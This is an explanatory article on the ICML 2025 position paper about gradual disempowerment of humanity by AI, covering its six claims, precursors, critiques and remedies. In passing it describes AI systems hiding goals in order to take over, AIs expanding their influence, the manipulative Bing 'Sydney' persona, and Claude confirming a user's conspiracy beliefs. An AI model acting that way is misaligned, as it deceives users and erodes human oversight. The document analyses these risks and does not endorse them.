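# The ICML 2025 Position Paper on Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment

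## What the paper claims and where the idea came from

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence as AI replaces people in one role after another, without any machine seizing power. The reasoning is that economies, governments and cultures treat people tolerably well in large part because they run on human work and thought. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, that reason weakens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the hypothesis under that name in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main research conferences in AI, published a shorter version that July.

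### The authors and the two versions

The paper has six authors. When it appeared, Jan Kulveit worked in the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague, Raymond Douglas at Telic Research, and Nora Ammann at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. Deger Turan ran the forecasting platform Metaculus. David Krueger and David Duvenaud are professors of machine learning in Montreal and Toronto respectively, and Duvenaud had earlier led a team at the AI company Anthropic.

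They posted the long version to the preprint server arXiv on 28 January 2025 and announced it on 30 January on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Submissions for ICML's position papers closed the same day. ICML had introduced this category for its 2024 conference, as Wagstaff (2023) announced in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*. A position paper argues for a view about what the field should do, while an ordinary conference paper reports a result. ICML told its reviewers to ask whether a position was compelling and deserved more exposure, whether or not they agreed with it. Acceptance therefore means that reviewers thought the argument worth hearing, and isn't evidence that they thought it correct. ICML gave twelve position papers that year a talk and another twelve a "spotlight". This one was an ordinary poster, according to *42nd ICML 2025* (2025)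 in the computer science bibliography dblp.

The rules of the track explain most of the differences between the versions. The January title, "Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", names a topic. ICML wanted titles that state a position, so the conference version is called "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The conference limited submissions to eight pages, and the published paper takes up eleven in the proceedings, including references. Authors also had to include a section called "Alternative Views" that answers at least one serious opposing position.

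The abstract changed less than the title. The January version said that, to the extent that institutions reward outcomes people do not want, AI may pursue those outcomes harder. The ICML version drops the condition and says that AI may "amplify existing misalignments". The scope and the conclusion are the same. Both abstracts omit two of the authors' bluntest claims, that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process and that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. Both claims appear in the lay summary that accompanies *Position* on the conference website.

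### Losing control without a takeover

Most work on existential risk from AI assumes that the catastrophe would be a single event. Either someone misuses AI, for instance to build a biological weapon, or an AI system hides its own goals until it is strong enough to act on them, then overpowers everyone. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Much safety research follows from this view, including tests for deception and dangerous abilities, and methods for keeping AI systems honest.

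Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people hand over roles to AI because it fills them better or more cheaply, and those who refuse lose ground to those who don't. The scenario involves no sudden jump in AI ability, no conspiracy among machines and no betrayal. A test that catches a scheming AI would do little to prevent it, so they call for research on how to estimate and protect the influence people still have, and on how large numbers of AI systems and institutions behave together at the scale of a civilisation.

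"Gradual" here means gradual compared with a coup, and *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that societies have changed radically within years. The paper presents disempowerment as a substantial risk. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, goes further and treats it as the baseline, meaning what happens if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. The phrase is also now used for almost any story in which people lose power slowly. The paper's thesis is narrower, that people lose power because institutions stop needing them.

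### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" in an unusually wide sense. AI researchers normally apply the word to an AI system that does what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to institutions, and they treat it as a matter of degree. A system is aligned to the extent that it satisfies what humans want, so a labour market or a ministry can be well or badly aligned. The paper's six claims are as follows.

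1. People take part in large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which respond to human action and shape everyone's future. These systems are "fairly aligned" today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these supports weaken, and outcomes might drift away from what people want.
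4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse. Money buys favourable policy, for example, and the policy brings in more money.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people would likely end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

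The sixth claim, about catastrophe, is much stronger than the third, that outcomes "might drift". Drift need not lead to catastrophe, since a government can ignore its citizens on many questions for decades and still keep them fed. The argument needs claims 4 and 5 to get from drift to catastrophe. Without them, the drift could stop at a level most people would find tolerable. A reader who doubts that the systems make one another worse therefore has reason to doubt the catastrophe, even after accepting the first three claims.

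The second claim has a different weakness, which the authors partly concede, in that history contains no clean test of it. They write that the importance of human participation is hard to see "because we have never seen its absence", which is a fair explanation of why people overlook it. They do draw one lesson from the past. Regimes have seized property, revoked rights and organised genocide, but even the worst of them depended on human labour. This left people some influence and brought the regimes down in the end if they failed to meet basic needs. AI could remove that dependence. Whether it ever constrained regimes as much as this suggests is open to argument, since some very brutal ones lasted a long time.

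### Steering, dependence and two degrees of loss

The second claim distinguishes explicit from implicit alignment. *Explicit alignment* is deliberate steering by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing one product over another. *Implicit alignment* is the pull towards human interests that comes from an institution's need for human work, thought and cooperation.

Buying a coffee involves both explicit and implicit alignment. A customer who walks past one café to reach a better one steers the economy slightly towards the coffee people like. The café also has to hire someone to make the coffee and pay them enough to turn up, and the wage lets that person influence, as a customer, what other businesses produce. Nobody has to intend this second effect. If the café, the roastery and the plantation were all automated, the customer could still choose between cafés, but only while they had money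 from something other than a wage. Explicit alignment therefore depends partly on implicit alignment, which is why the third claim is that both weaken at once.

The same customer can lose influence to two degrees. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be better off but have less influence. For example, if human incomes rise but automated firms' spending on one another rises much faster, the customer can buy better coffee but has a shrinking share in deciding what the economy makes. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. This happens if other bidders take so much of the land, water and energy that the customer cannot afford food.

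Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival directly. But the field defines an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so a situation where people live comfortably but have no say over the future might also qualify. Reasonable people disagree about how bad that would be because their values differ, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the answer. They argue that human flourishing uses a substantial share of the world's resources, and that people without influence could not count on keeping that share.

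### Are today's institutions "fairly aligned"?

Readers outside AI research may find the first claim the hardest to accept, because many people would not describe their government or economy as fairly aligned with what they want. The authors address this in their first footnote, where they deny that present systems fully satisfy human preferences or that they are just or ethical. They claim only that these systems are aligned to some degree and that AI threatens this alignment.

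That is weaker than the main text's claim that these systems "broadly" produce what people prefer, and a critic writing in 2026 focused on the difference. The critic argues that the paper overstates how well these systems served people before AI. In the critic's view, public understanding and institutional competence were declining well before AI arrived, so their decline contributes to dependence on AI as well as resulting from it. The critic cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. The critic also cites an international literacy assessment in which the share of American adults at or below the lowest level rose from 19% to 28% between 2017 and 2023.

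This is a weaker objection than it first seems to the claim that things could get worse. The argument requires only that there is some alignment to lose, and there is some even in the footnote's version. A low starting point also makes the danger more pressing, because a public that already struggles to correct its institutions is less likely to notice them getting worse, and remedies that rely on alert voters become less promising.

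The evidence from Gilens and Page is harder to reconcile with the second claim, though the critic does not press the point. In the years Gilens and Page studied, the American state depended on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and labour about as much as any state does. If majorities still lost most of their disagreements with elites, then being needed does not give people much control over policy. Other political scientists dispute how to read the data, partly because majorities and elites often want the same things. Perhaps being needed secures more basic things, such as wages, schools, roads and a government that prefers its population alive and healthy. Losing these would still be a great loss. But implicit alignment would then secure only a minimum, which is less than the phrase "fairly aligned" suggests.

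### Earlier versions of the idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow route to catastrophe more than twenty years earlier. *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts disasters by how they unfold and calls the drawn-out ones "whimpers". In the whimper that worried Bostrom most, machine intelligences and uploads (human minds running on computers) copy themselves almost instantly, which speeds evolution up enormously. Bostrom uses the word "hobbyists" for those who spend some of their resources on unprofitable things that humans value. They fall behind those who put everything into growth. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had while their share of the total shrank. Otherwise, they would probably die out. Bostrom was thus already distinguishing relative from absolute disempowerment. But the competitors in this scenario are types of mind spreading across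 space, and the essay does not explain why present-day economies and states look after people or how they might stop.

In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analysed how worker-replacing technology affects wages and inequality, up to the point where machines dominate human labour. They found that under plausible conditions taxes could compensate the people who lose out. This would require a government willing to levy the taxes and pass on the money. Kulveit and colleagues ask why a government would remain willing once it no longer depended on those people.

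Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, brought the idea of a slow AI catastrophe into mainstream AI safety with *What failure looks like* (2019). Half of that essay describes a world that gets steadily better at pursuing whatever it can measure, and so goes out "with a whimper". The other half describes AI systems that develop a tendency to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. In both halves, the trouble starts because machine learning produces systems that optimise the wrong thing. The 2025 paper's argument is meant to hold even if every AI does what its owner intends, a claim that many of its critics reject.

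The closest precursor is a story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies large-scale risks by who is responsible for them. Companies adopt AI managers, then AI engineers. Firms that keep human staff cannot match the prices of those that don't, and they close. The automated firms find it quicker to deal with one another, until mining, construction, freight and manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Life improves for a while. Then the firms, which no longer have any commercial reason to protect people, deplete the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen. By this time people depend on the firms too heavily to switch them off. Critch and Russell class this as a case in which no one in particular is to blame. The story contains nearly every element of the later economic argument, but governments appear mainly as regulators who cannot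 keep up, and culture barely appears. Kulveit and colleagues analyse government and culture in the same way as the economy, and argue that the institutions that might have restrained the companies are losing their own reasons to serve people at the same time.

Kasirzadeh's paper, a year before theirs, supplied the general contrast between decisive and "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The risk Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither the fragility nor the trigger. On their account, the economy could keep growing and the government could remain stable while ordinary people lost almost all influence over both.

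## How economies, states and cultures could stop serving people

### Work, wages and the pressure to automate

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and by the paper's figures labour has earned around 60% of GDP for over a century. In the American economy, people mostly produce things for other people, who pay for them largely with money from work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does the work, the money will by default stop going to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what workers would have bought. Earlier machines didn't have this effect because each took over a narrow task, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move on to harder work, which AI may also be able to do.

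The paper names four pressures on firms to adopt AI. The first is competition, since a firm whose managers check every decision may lose to one that lets AI choose suppliers and investments immediately. The second is scale, because a trained model can be copied using only computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. The third is regulation, which requires employers to provide a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions for human workers but not for software. The fourth is expectations. If people think AI will soon do a job, students have little reason to learn it and employers have little reason to teach it. Skilled people then become scarcer, which makes automation more necessary. This last pressure could do damage even if AI turned out less capable than everyone expected.

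Many economists would object that there is no fixed amount of work, and that the principle of comparative advantage implies people can always earn something by doing whatever they are least bad at, even if machines do everything better. Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, accepted this in principle in an interview with 80,000 Hours, whose podcast often covers AI risk. But hiring people can create problems beyond the wage bill. Businesses wouldn't want to employ twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it. Once offices and factories run at machine speed, adding a person might slow them down and introduce errors, leaving the business worse off even if the person worked for free. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to buy food.

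The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The usual explanation is that while machines can do only some tasks, the rest depend on scarce human labour, so growing output raises pay. When few tasks remain, too many workers compete for them, and pay drops towards the cost of using a machine. The model is only an illustration and gives no dates, but if it is roughly right, years of rising wages would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

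### What the American figures show

Employee pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This figure is not directly comparable with the paper's 60%, because the two series measure different things. The new figure covers employees only, while broader measures, such as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*, also count what self-employed people earn from their work.

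*A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that labour's share, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. S&P Global (2026) gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s, 61.7% for the 1990s and 55.5% since the start of 2020. On these figures, the share that the position paper calls "remarkably stable" had been falling for about two decades when the paper appeared, and most of the fall came before AI could do much office work.

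AI is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the decline in workers' share of income, and nobody has shown that it caused the latest drop. GDN Online (2026) attributes the long fall to weaker unions and to manufacturing moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a potential recent factor. Part of the growth in non-wage income went to the government rather than to companies, according to *The false panic over workers' declining share of income* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington think tank.

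A fall in labour's share of output can matter even while wages grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output rises from 100 to 700, labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, and the government taxes all income at a flat 25%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 700 |
| Wages | 60 | 70 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 630 |
| Tax revenue | 25 | 175 |
| Part of revenue from wages | 15 | 17.5 |

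If total income grew sevenfold while the share paid as wages fell from 60% to 10%, workers as a group would earn about 17% more than before. But businesses would have much more reason to cater to whoever receives the other 90%. In the paper's terms, this is relative disempowerment.

### Could people live on capital?

Tom Davidson, who also researches the risk of AI-assisted coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the 630 would go to people. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They don't need to be good at investing, since AIs can invest for them. If AIs do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers may push wages down to the cost of running them. Failing that, governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds. Davidson also sees no competitive reason for AIs to own anything, because a person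 can give an AI complete freedom to make money and still keep what it makes. He does expect wealth to become very concentrated among humans, since only a small fraction of people own much capital.

Kulveit replied in the comments that people in Britain and America think of property rights as very stable, though these rights depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson answered that people already depend on the state completely, and asked why this would matter more once their income came from shares. Duvenaud's interview seems to contain the right answer. People who lose their savings today can go back to work and start again, but if nobody will pay for their work, one confiscation or fraud could ruin them for good. Even if the state is no more likely to fail them than it is now, a failure would do them far more harm.

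Duvenaud also worries about access to investments. At the time of the interview, many of the big AI companies were still private, so an ordinary person who foresaw the AI boom could not invest in them directly. However, a commenter on Davidson's post objected that such restrictions apply to AIs at least as much as to people. The restrictions are a reason to expect wealth to collect among well-connected investors, which Davidson predicts and the paper does not. Evidence on investment returns also supports Davidson's prediction. The economist Thomas Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010. Piketty's explanation, which Trammell discusses in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, is that larger funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments.

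Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which the paper cites, makes the most developed case against relying on capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they were minor players at best, even though industry needed enormous investment and they had seemed perfectly placed to provide it. In Millidge's account, the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms that the landowners didn't own and would have struggled to identify. Modern index funds would not have helped them, because they track established companies and miss most start-ups. Owners also know much less than managers about what a company is doing, so they may control little of what they own.

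Small losses in the original owners' share of the economy compound. If they keep a fraction *r* of their share in each round of growth, they hold *r*ⁿ of it after *n* rounds. Losing 1% a round halves the share after about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents probably capture less than half of the value in practice, and at *r* = 0.5 about 3% of the share is left after five rounds. Faster growth also shortens the rounds, so the share shrinks sooner.

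This calculation assumes that the owners' losses go to somebody else. That happened in the Industrial Revolution because the new industrialists kept their profits. If the newcomers are AIs that belong to people, people as a group lose nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Millidge's essay compared well-aligned AI to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Such aristocrats would have been hard to displace.

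The dilution argument describes what would happen if AIs could keep wealth for themselves, but it doesn't explain why people would let them. Millidge thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build AIs that are independent in this way. Duvenaud gives a political reason. A society in which the most productive and persuasive beings can never own anything seems unstable to him, and he thinks some of them would win legal rights sooner or later. He admits that this is fuzzy and that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income. The aristocrats are an ambiguous precedent for such a loss. One commenter on Millidge's essay noted that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, and others replied that most of the old landowning class has disappeared.

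### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Davidson's fallback of taxing AI income depends on a willing government, as do the taxes that Korinek and Stiglitz analysed. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways governments have needed their citizens. Citizens pay taxes, so a state that wants revenue has to keep them productive, for example by educating them. They also staff the army and the police. A government that mistreats the population is mistreating its soldiers' families, and soldiers can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Lastly, citizens work as officials and judges, who use discretion when they apply the law. The paper cites Charles Tilly for the view that this dependence made states more responsive. It gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that had to invest in education and the rule of law, and became democracies after two generations.

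AI could weaken all three kinds of leverage. In the illustration above, a tax strike by every wage earner would at first have cost the government 60% of its revenue, but later only 10%. Automated surveillance might let a state break up protests before they start. Soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their families, but automated weapons wouldn't. Duvenaud points out that someone who announces a coup on the radio today still has to win over commanders and soldiers, and that anyone who knows a soldier can call and ask what is going on. With a robot army, whoever had administrator access would hold power. Rulers might also prefer AI officials because AI systems, if successfully controlled, wouldn't take bribes or build rival power bases. Even a government that didn't want these powers might automate for fear of falling behind other countries.

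Governments could come to see politically active citizens as a problem. Duvenaud expects that if people's only income is a state payment, they will only be able to get ahead by campaigning for more money for their own group. Politics would then become a full-time contest with very high stakes, and governments would have a reason to insulate themselves from it.

The best existing evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. The paper draws on 1980s research on Arab oil states, where the lack of taxes reduced political engagement and rulers used oil money to keep elites and the military loyal. This supports the claim that citizens lose leverage when the state depends on them less. But several of these states also spend generously on their citizens, which looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway was a stable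 democracy before it found oil and remained one. Perhaps the strength of a country's institutions when the new income arrives matters most, in which case established democracies have better prospects than the comparison with Arab oil states suggests. However, every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so none shows what happens when a government needs neither.

### What happened to the kings

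Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence over the state, but doubts that leaders would lose theirs. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would have AI advisers to warn them of the danger, and these leaders would be few enough to strike a deal. Unless the AI is misaligned, Davidson expects power to concentrate in their hands.

Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. The British government does many things in the name of the King, who decides almost none of them. Its tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in about the 13th century. Kings then could spend the money and had a lot of say over what people paid, but now they have almost none.

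A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied Parliament, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted tighter limits. Britain lost its American colonies over unpopular taxes, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. British monarchs gave up the rest of their power peacefully only after all this. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by bloodless surrender in others, which is much closer to the conventional takeover story than to gradual disempowerment.

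This objection seriously weakens the analogy. British history does show that a title can outlast its power, and some of the decline was peaceful. No monarch has vetoed a bill since 1708, for example. But the kings lost power to a Parliament that could raise both money and armies. Kulveit's comparison works only if something inside an AI-run government would have similar leverage over the people nominally in charge, and that depends largely on whose orders the government's AI systems follow.

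Another commenter's explanation fits the paper better than Kulveit's own. Medieval kings were useful to their lords because the royal court settled disputes that might otherwise have led to bloodshed. When kings gathered real power for themselves, this reason for having a king disappeared. If that is right, kings were secure while powerful people needed them. The paper claims the same about everyone else.

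### Ideas that no longer need people

Most of the best writers were commoners, and reading them may also have persuaded some kings and aristocrats that the people should have more power. The paper makes a similar argument about culture, with AI systems in place of the writers.

Culture, in the paper, includes beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Kulveit and colleagues borrow from research on cultural evolution and treat these as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts to remember it and pass it on. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels often spread because it helped the groups that had it. Harmful ideas spread too, but only to a limited extent, because a group ruined by an idea tended to lose out to other groups, and the idea disappeared with it. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect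 that rejected violence and sex and died out, though a crusade against them was a major cause. Kulveit and colleagues call this protection against harmful ideas imperfect.

Once AI systems write, recommend and even read much of what circulates, an idea could spread because machines find it easy to process and copy, whether or not it benefits people. AI could also test far more variants than people can, and find new ways to exploit human weaknesses before anyone learns to resist them. People will have good reasons to let this happen. AI companions can offer unlimited patience and affection, which few people get from their friends, and those who opt out may be cut off from everyone else. In the milder outcome, human culture might thrive and still be marginal. The authors compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution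 than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

The authors' early example of an idea that machines help to spread is "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another without anyone intending it. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour. The authors say that the actual harm was small.

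Davidson agreed that cultural evolution becomes more dangerous when society no longer needs productive people, but thought that people with money would still control demand. Even if AIs produced most of the culture, they would have to make what paying humans wanted. People who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit answered that this treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what consumers will want to buy. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson replied that humans would own the AIs that produced culture, and so would still control what shaped their preferences.

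Kulveit is right that spending power is a weak safeguard if the things people buy also change what they want. But their wants wouldn't necessarily change for the worse, and one commenter gave a reason for hope. The French court put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because nobody on its own side was as witty. If AI makes witty content cheap to produce, groups that favour human interests might pay for only 1% of the content and still be about as entertaining as their opponents, and people could choose the message they liked better. This relies on people choosing well. Duvenaud's example of clickbait is less encouraging. Viewers often regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know what they are doing, but those who make something more worthwhile get fewer views.

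## Why repairing one institution may not be enough, and the remedies proposed

Societies often use one institution to correct another. If clickbait does harm, lawmakers can regulate it. If lawmakers stop listening, journalists and voters can object. If wages fall, the government can tax and redistribute. Kulveit and colleagues argue in their fifth claim that such repairs may stop working once all these institutions depend less on people.

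### How the burden shifts

Repairing one institution may not be enough, partly because institutions can push each other towards any values. For decades, tobacco companies spent part of their profits on lobbying legislators and on research to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Doctors and campaigners later persuaded many of the same legislatures to tax cigarettes and restrict advertising. Both sides used money, expertise and public opinion to change the law, and health campaigners won some of these contests because enough people cared about health and had the means to fight for it. If AI deprives most people of those means, whoever still has them can keep influencing the law in the same ways.

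Another reason is that using one institution to correct a second puts more weight on the first. Redistribution is the clearest example.

1. AI takes over most paid work, and people lose their wages.
2. The government taxes the companies that run the AI and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry.
3. Citizens now depend on the government for most of what they have. They can't go on strike, and they have no wage to fall back on if the payment shrinks.
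4. The government's revenue comes from AI companies, so it no longer depends on its citizens' taxes. In this respect it resembles a rentier state.
5. The companies can threaten to move abroad or invest less. Citizens have no comparable threat except their votes.

The payment makes up for lost wages, but people's welfare now depends on the government, which has less reason than before to look after them. Voters could still throw out a government that cut the payment, so the fifth step need not end badly. That depends on elections staying fair and on what voters come to believe, so the outcome then depends on culture.

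The same incentives also act on every institution at once. Ministries and companies both want quick, cheap decisions, and publishers want cheap articles. The institution that people turn to for help may therefore be automating as fast as the one they want to fix.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson sketches a way for people to avoid depending on the state for an annual payment. The government would tax AI and give everyone some money, which the law would require them to invest, spending only the interest. This would probably be safer than an annual payment, because confiscating property is harder than trimming a budget, although the state would still have to enforce the law. It would protect people's income better than their influence. If people spent everything their investments earned, their capital would stay the same size while the total grew. If total capital grew by 10%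 a year, their share would halve in about seven years. To keep their share, they would have to reinvest much of what they earned.

### Feedback in either direction

Davidson also asks why economies, states and cultures that start out good would not keep each other good. He read the paper as saying that people lose their economic power first, and then their hold on culture and the state. Since he expects people to keep their wealth, he also expects them to keep their hold on culture and the state.

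The amount of influence people lose could depend heavily on how strongly institutions are linked. Suppose that automation directly reduces people's influence over each institution by a fraction *d*, and that a fraction *k* of the loss in the other institutions carries over to each one. The total loss *L* in each is then *d* + *kL*, which gives *L* = *d*/(1 − *k*). If *d* is 10%, people lose 12.5% of their influence when *k* is 0.2, 20% when it is 0.5, and all of it when it is 0.9. Kulveit and colleagues give examples of such links but don't estimate their strength, so their fifth claim explains how disempowerment could compound but not how likely that is.

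One of the paper's co-authors replied to Davidson that the most worrying case is that the winning ideas favour handing as much power as possible to AI as quickly as possible, which could happen even while people were still rich. This worried the co-author more than people failing to get a basic income. Davidson accepted that ordinary economic competition would push culture in this direction, but thought it clearer to describe the problem as competitive pressure to hand over to misaligned AI than as an interplay of three institutions.

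In trying to strengthen the paper's case, Davidson described how such ideas might win. People like beliefs that justify what they are already doing, so those who profit from leaving AI largely unrestricted will tend to decide that this is good, or at least that nobody can stop it. Those who disagree will start fewer AI companies and so have less money and influence. Companies will have little reason to sell AI systems that tell customers unwelcome truths about the consequences. Davidson found the story coherent but doubted that culture would change so much, partly because big changes often happen only after an older generation dies, and people in this future may live very long lives. The reply in the comments was that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they stop working and fall out of touch, and that the paper predicts the same for almost everyone.

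This answers Davidson's question better than the redistribution example does, because it doesn't assume that people become poor first. But it relies on a forecast about which ideas will spread, and such forecasts are hard to test.

### Four groups of remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy: measuring human influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening human influence, and aligning whole systems of people and AIs.

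Labour's share of income is one available measure of human influence. The position paper also proposes tracking how many large companies AI effectively controls, how much popular content it produces, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. It is hard to tell whether AI is helping people or replacing them. A doctor who uses AI to spot tumours may have gained influence over the diagnosis, while one who signs whatever the AI writes has lost it, and the hospital's statistics might look the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats the position paper's call for work on this distinction, on tipping points and on which interventions work. It adds that even for military AI alone, the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. With a clearer concept, researchers could follow the same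 organisations over time and perhaps detect a loss of control before the worst effects arrive.

Davidson would leave much of the work until later, arguing that if the process is gradual, people will understand it better once it has begun and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is a reasonable argument for postponing remedies that depend on details nobody yet knows, but a poor one for postponing measurement, since waiting is safe only if someone notices the problem while people still have enough influence to act on it.

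**Limiting AI influence.** Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax revenue from AI progressively, using some of the money to keep people involved in important sectors. Cultural norms could also favour human agency. The authors regard most such limits as stopgaps. Each limit sacrifices something useful, and as AI becomes more capable, the sacrifice grows and so does the temptation to evade the limit. The limits also need international coordination, because a country that acts alone may lose its companies to another.

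The tax has its own problems. A commenter on Davidson's post, who thought taxing machines would be about as hard as taxing corporations, pointed out that an AI business could blur the line between consumption and investment. If it buys chips to run more copies of itself, for example, a tax office may struggle to tell whether it has spent its profits or reinvested them. A successful tax would also make the state depend more on AI revenue, which is the fourth step of the redistribution example. The tax may still be worth having, but citizens would also need some other protection.

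*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that oversight rules face a different pressure. Once automated systems allocate resources at high speed, human deliberation looks like an expensive bottleneck, and institutions have good reason to remove it. The paper therefore rejects the framing that leads to fixes such as better management of officials' attention or a right to contest decisions. Courts are a partial counterexample, because democracies keep slow and expensive trials that the law guarantees. In the United States, however, plea bargains have replaced most criminal trials, which is the kind of erosion one would expect if the argument is right.

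To strengthen human influence, the paper suggests faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and a requirement that AI systems and their outputs be understandable to people. It also proposes *AI delegates*, which would represent a person's interests while keeping up with other AIs. A delegate might read every planning application in a town and object to the ones its owner would dislike. Whether delegates would be enough depends partly on how well developers can align them, but even a loyal delegate could harm other people.

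*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an AI assistant helped one person in a grid world that a bystander also used. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and serve its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings. When it instead tried to maximise its user's ability to affect the world, the figure was 27%. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. Grid worlds are very different from politics, and an assistant that serves only one person is not a fair test of a scheme that would give everyone a delegate. Still, the gap suggests that the assistant's exact objective matters a great deal. Even if everyone had a delegate, richer people might have better ones, just as they often have better lawyers in litigation.

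**Aligning whole systems.** The most ambitious proposal is what the authors call "ecosystem alignment", research on how to keep human values in force across a civilisation of interacting people, AIs and institutions. It responds most directly to the fifth claim, because it would treat the links between institutions as part of the problem. It is also the vaguest of the four proposals, and unlike a tax on AI revenue, it can't yet be drafted as a bill. This is a large part of why the authors say that no one, themselves included, has a "concrete plausible plan".

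### What researchers have measured since

The idea has reached a wider audience than most conference papers do. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, recommends more research in its profile of the problem because it is unclear which interventions would work best. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that researchers want preparations to begin now.

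*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Douglas and Duvenaud co-wrote after working on the position paper, measures a related effect in individuals. It analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

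| What the conversation could distort | Example | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy | 0.076% | 0.048% |
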